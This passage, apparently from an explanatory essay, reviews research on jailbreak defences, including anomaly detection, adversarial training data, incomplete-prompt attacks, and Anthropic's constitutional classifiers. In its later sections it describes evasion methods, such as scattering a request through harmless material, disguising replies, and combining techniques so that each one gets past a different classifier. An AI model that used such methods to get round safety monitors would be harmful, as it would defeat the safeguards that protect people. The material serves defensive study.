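The detector still catches 95% of jailbreaks and flags 5% of harmless requests overall, but fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are jailbreaks. To raise that share to half, it would have to flag fewer than about one harmless request in a thousand. The false alarms are also spread unevenly, since half of the people who write in an unusual form would have their requests blocked.

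Strangeness alone is therefore a poor sign of an attack. Developers could still use it to choose which requests to check more closely, if they can run the closer check on several thousand requests for every hundred jailbreaks.

### Training on more forms

The most direct response to a gap in safety training is to fill it. *WildTeaming* (2024) was an early large-scale attempt. According to Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), it grouped real jailbreaks by style and built WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 examples.

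No such collection can be complete. Timm and colleagues catalogued 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, including 21 additions that a jailbreak can include or omit. Those 21 alone allow 2²¹, or about two million, combinations, and the other building blocks multiply that number. One more optional addition would roughly double the total. Even if there were only 100 million combinations and every example in WildJailbreak used a different one, the collection would cover about a quarter of 1% of them.

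But a list is unnecessary if the model learns the right rule, just as a child can learn to add without seeing every pair of numbers. Suppose the model refuses when a score *s* is positive, and

$$s=h-\sum_i b_i x_i-\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

Here *h* is the strength of the harm signal, and $x_i$ is 1 if ingredient *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. $b_i$ is how much ingredient *i* weakens refusal on its own, and $c_{ij}$ is the extra effect of combining ingredients *i* and *j*. If every $c_{ij}$ is zero, training has to correct only 67 numbers, and the model will then resist every combination. If pairs do have extra effects, there are up to 2,211 more numbers to correct, and effects that need three or more ingredients would add many more. For a quiz assistant that had learned to refuse whenever someone wants the answers, however they ask, every $b_i$ and $c_{ij}$ would be zero.

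If jailbreaks depend on particular combinations, many should still work after a model is trained on the separate ingredients. Otherwise, that training should protect against even combinations that no one has listed. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports the encouraging result that training on varied mixtures of known skills helped models resist later attacks.

A defence against a narrower problem was much less successful. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, examined requests that stop mid-sentence to get the model to finish the sentence before it refuses. They distinguished nine forms of these prompts and used examples of three to train a Llama 3 model to break off and refuse immediately. The model clearly improved on one of those three forms and hardly changed on the other two. It also improved on one of the six forms left out of the training, but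 stayed about the same or got worse on the rest.

The same training raised the attack success rate on Qwen 3 4B. Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen normally steers a request towards a safe interpretation, and that training it to refuse bluntly interfered with this.

The poor results on two of the forms are the hardest for the coverage version to explain, because the training included those forms. There may have been too few examples, or the model may have learned to recognise one distinctive phrase, as Kim and colleagues suspect. Competing objectives are another possible explanation, because breaking off in mid-sentence conflicts with what the model has learned about writing coherent text.

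A further experiment supports this. Kim and colleagues identified units in the network that are active at the end of a sentence, then raised their activity from a quarter of its normal level to twice normal. The model refused sooner, although the researchers had taught it nothing about new forms. At four times the normal level, it produced unrelated text instead. This is one study of small models with a light form of training, and the researchers counted any trace of harmful content as a success. Unfinished sentences are also common in ordinary text, so the study is better evidence about how training generalises than about rare combinations.

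A defence can be limited to certain subjects as well as to certain forms of input. Timm and colleagues compared xAI's Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, and found that the number of expert-designed combinations that worked reliably on biological requests fell from ten to none. In the other four areas, about as many worked as before, or more. xAI's changes seem to have protected one subject without making the model better at resisting the combinations in general.

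### Checking the answer as well as the question

Anthropic's researchers found in preliminary experiments that training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably protect it in other settings, such as computer code rather than ordinary text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead guarded Claude with two separate language models that act as classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other reads Claude's reply as it appears and can stop it. To train them, the researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and had a model generate examples of both. They then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination.

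Checking the reply avoids much of the difficulty with unfamiliar input, because a strange question can have an ordinary answer. Someone could write their request for the quiz answers in rhyme, Zulu or cipher, but if the assistant responds with a list of answers, a checker only has to recognise the list.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training. The model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 95% may be slightly too high, because the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using jailbreak attempts as well as harmless conversations. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

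The output classifier did even better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. Although the inputs were new, Claude's replies may still have resembled those in the training data. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to damage the replies more, which may have made them look suspicious.

Training on more types of transformation or on more data generally improved detection of attacks left out of training. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. These results are stronger evidence for wide training than the study of incomplete prompts is against it, but the two may not conflict. Wide training might fill gaps in coverage equally well in classifiers and chatbots, yet leave chatbots vulnerable to attacks that exploit competing objectives, which classifiers don't have.

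Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten, partly because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The most successful attempts mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent or drew out very long replies, and none of the successes used well-known elaborate jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues add that many of these attempts exploited weaknesses in the scoring and probably obtained less useful information than their scores suggest. Still, attackers did better with fairly ordinary language once the system covered unusual forms well.

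Testers later found ways past the pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. Other attacks have the model disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without seeing the question. In the quiz example, the reply would be a knitting pattern whose stitches stand for the answers.

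Someone who combines the two techniques can get past both classifiers when neither technique would be enough alone. A combination can be much more effective than its parts because each part gets past a different defence, however common or rare the combination is. Some of the strong combinations that researchers find in commercial services may work this way, and tests on the complete service can't distinguish them from combinations that confuse the model.

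Simpler filters can also miss composed prompts. Hossain and colleagues trained models to write prompts that combine several techniques, and a small filter designed to spot malicious prompts missed a substantial share of them. They didn't compare these with prompts that used each technique separately, so the filter may have missed them because of a single technique rather than the combination.

Anthropic's solution was a classifier that reads the reply together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and several others, and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

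| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| The same approach in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The numbers of vulnerabilities are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the second would still do this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and luck would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats attempts as independent, and one person may send hundreds of similar messages. Experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks for the two-stage system that worked on all the questions, though only with substantial effort and automated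 tools.

The disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic ran the final version on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, and it refused 0.05% of requests. It kept false alarms this low by checking in stages. A linear probe monitors Claude's activations throughout each exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

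Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar probe on about 7,000 attempts by people whose attacks were not used in training. Claude gave a harmful answer that the probe missed in only about 1.4% of these attempts. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so Claude's activations seem to contain evidence of harm that the separate classifiers miss. This counts against the idea that a successful jailbreak prevents the model from detecting that what it is doing is harmful. However, the probe reads Claude's activations during the reply as well as the question, so it may be picking up harm that Claude detects only once it has begun to answer.
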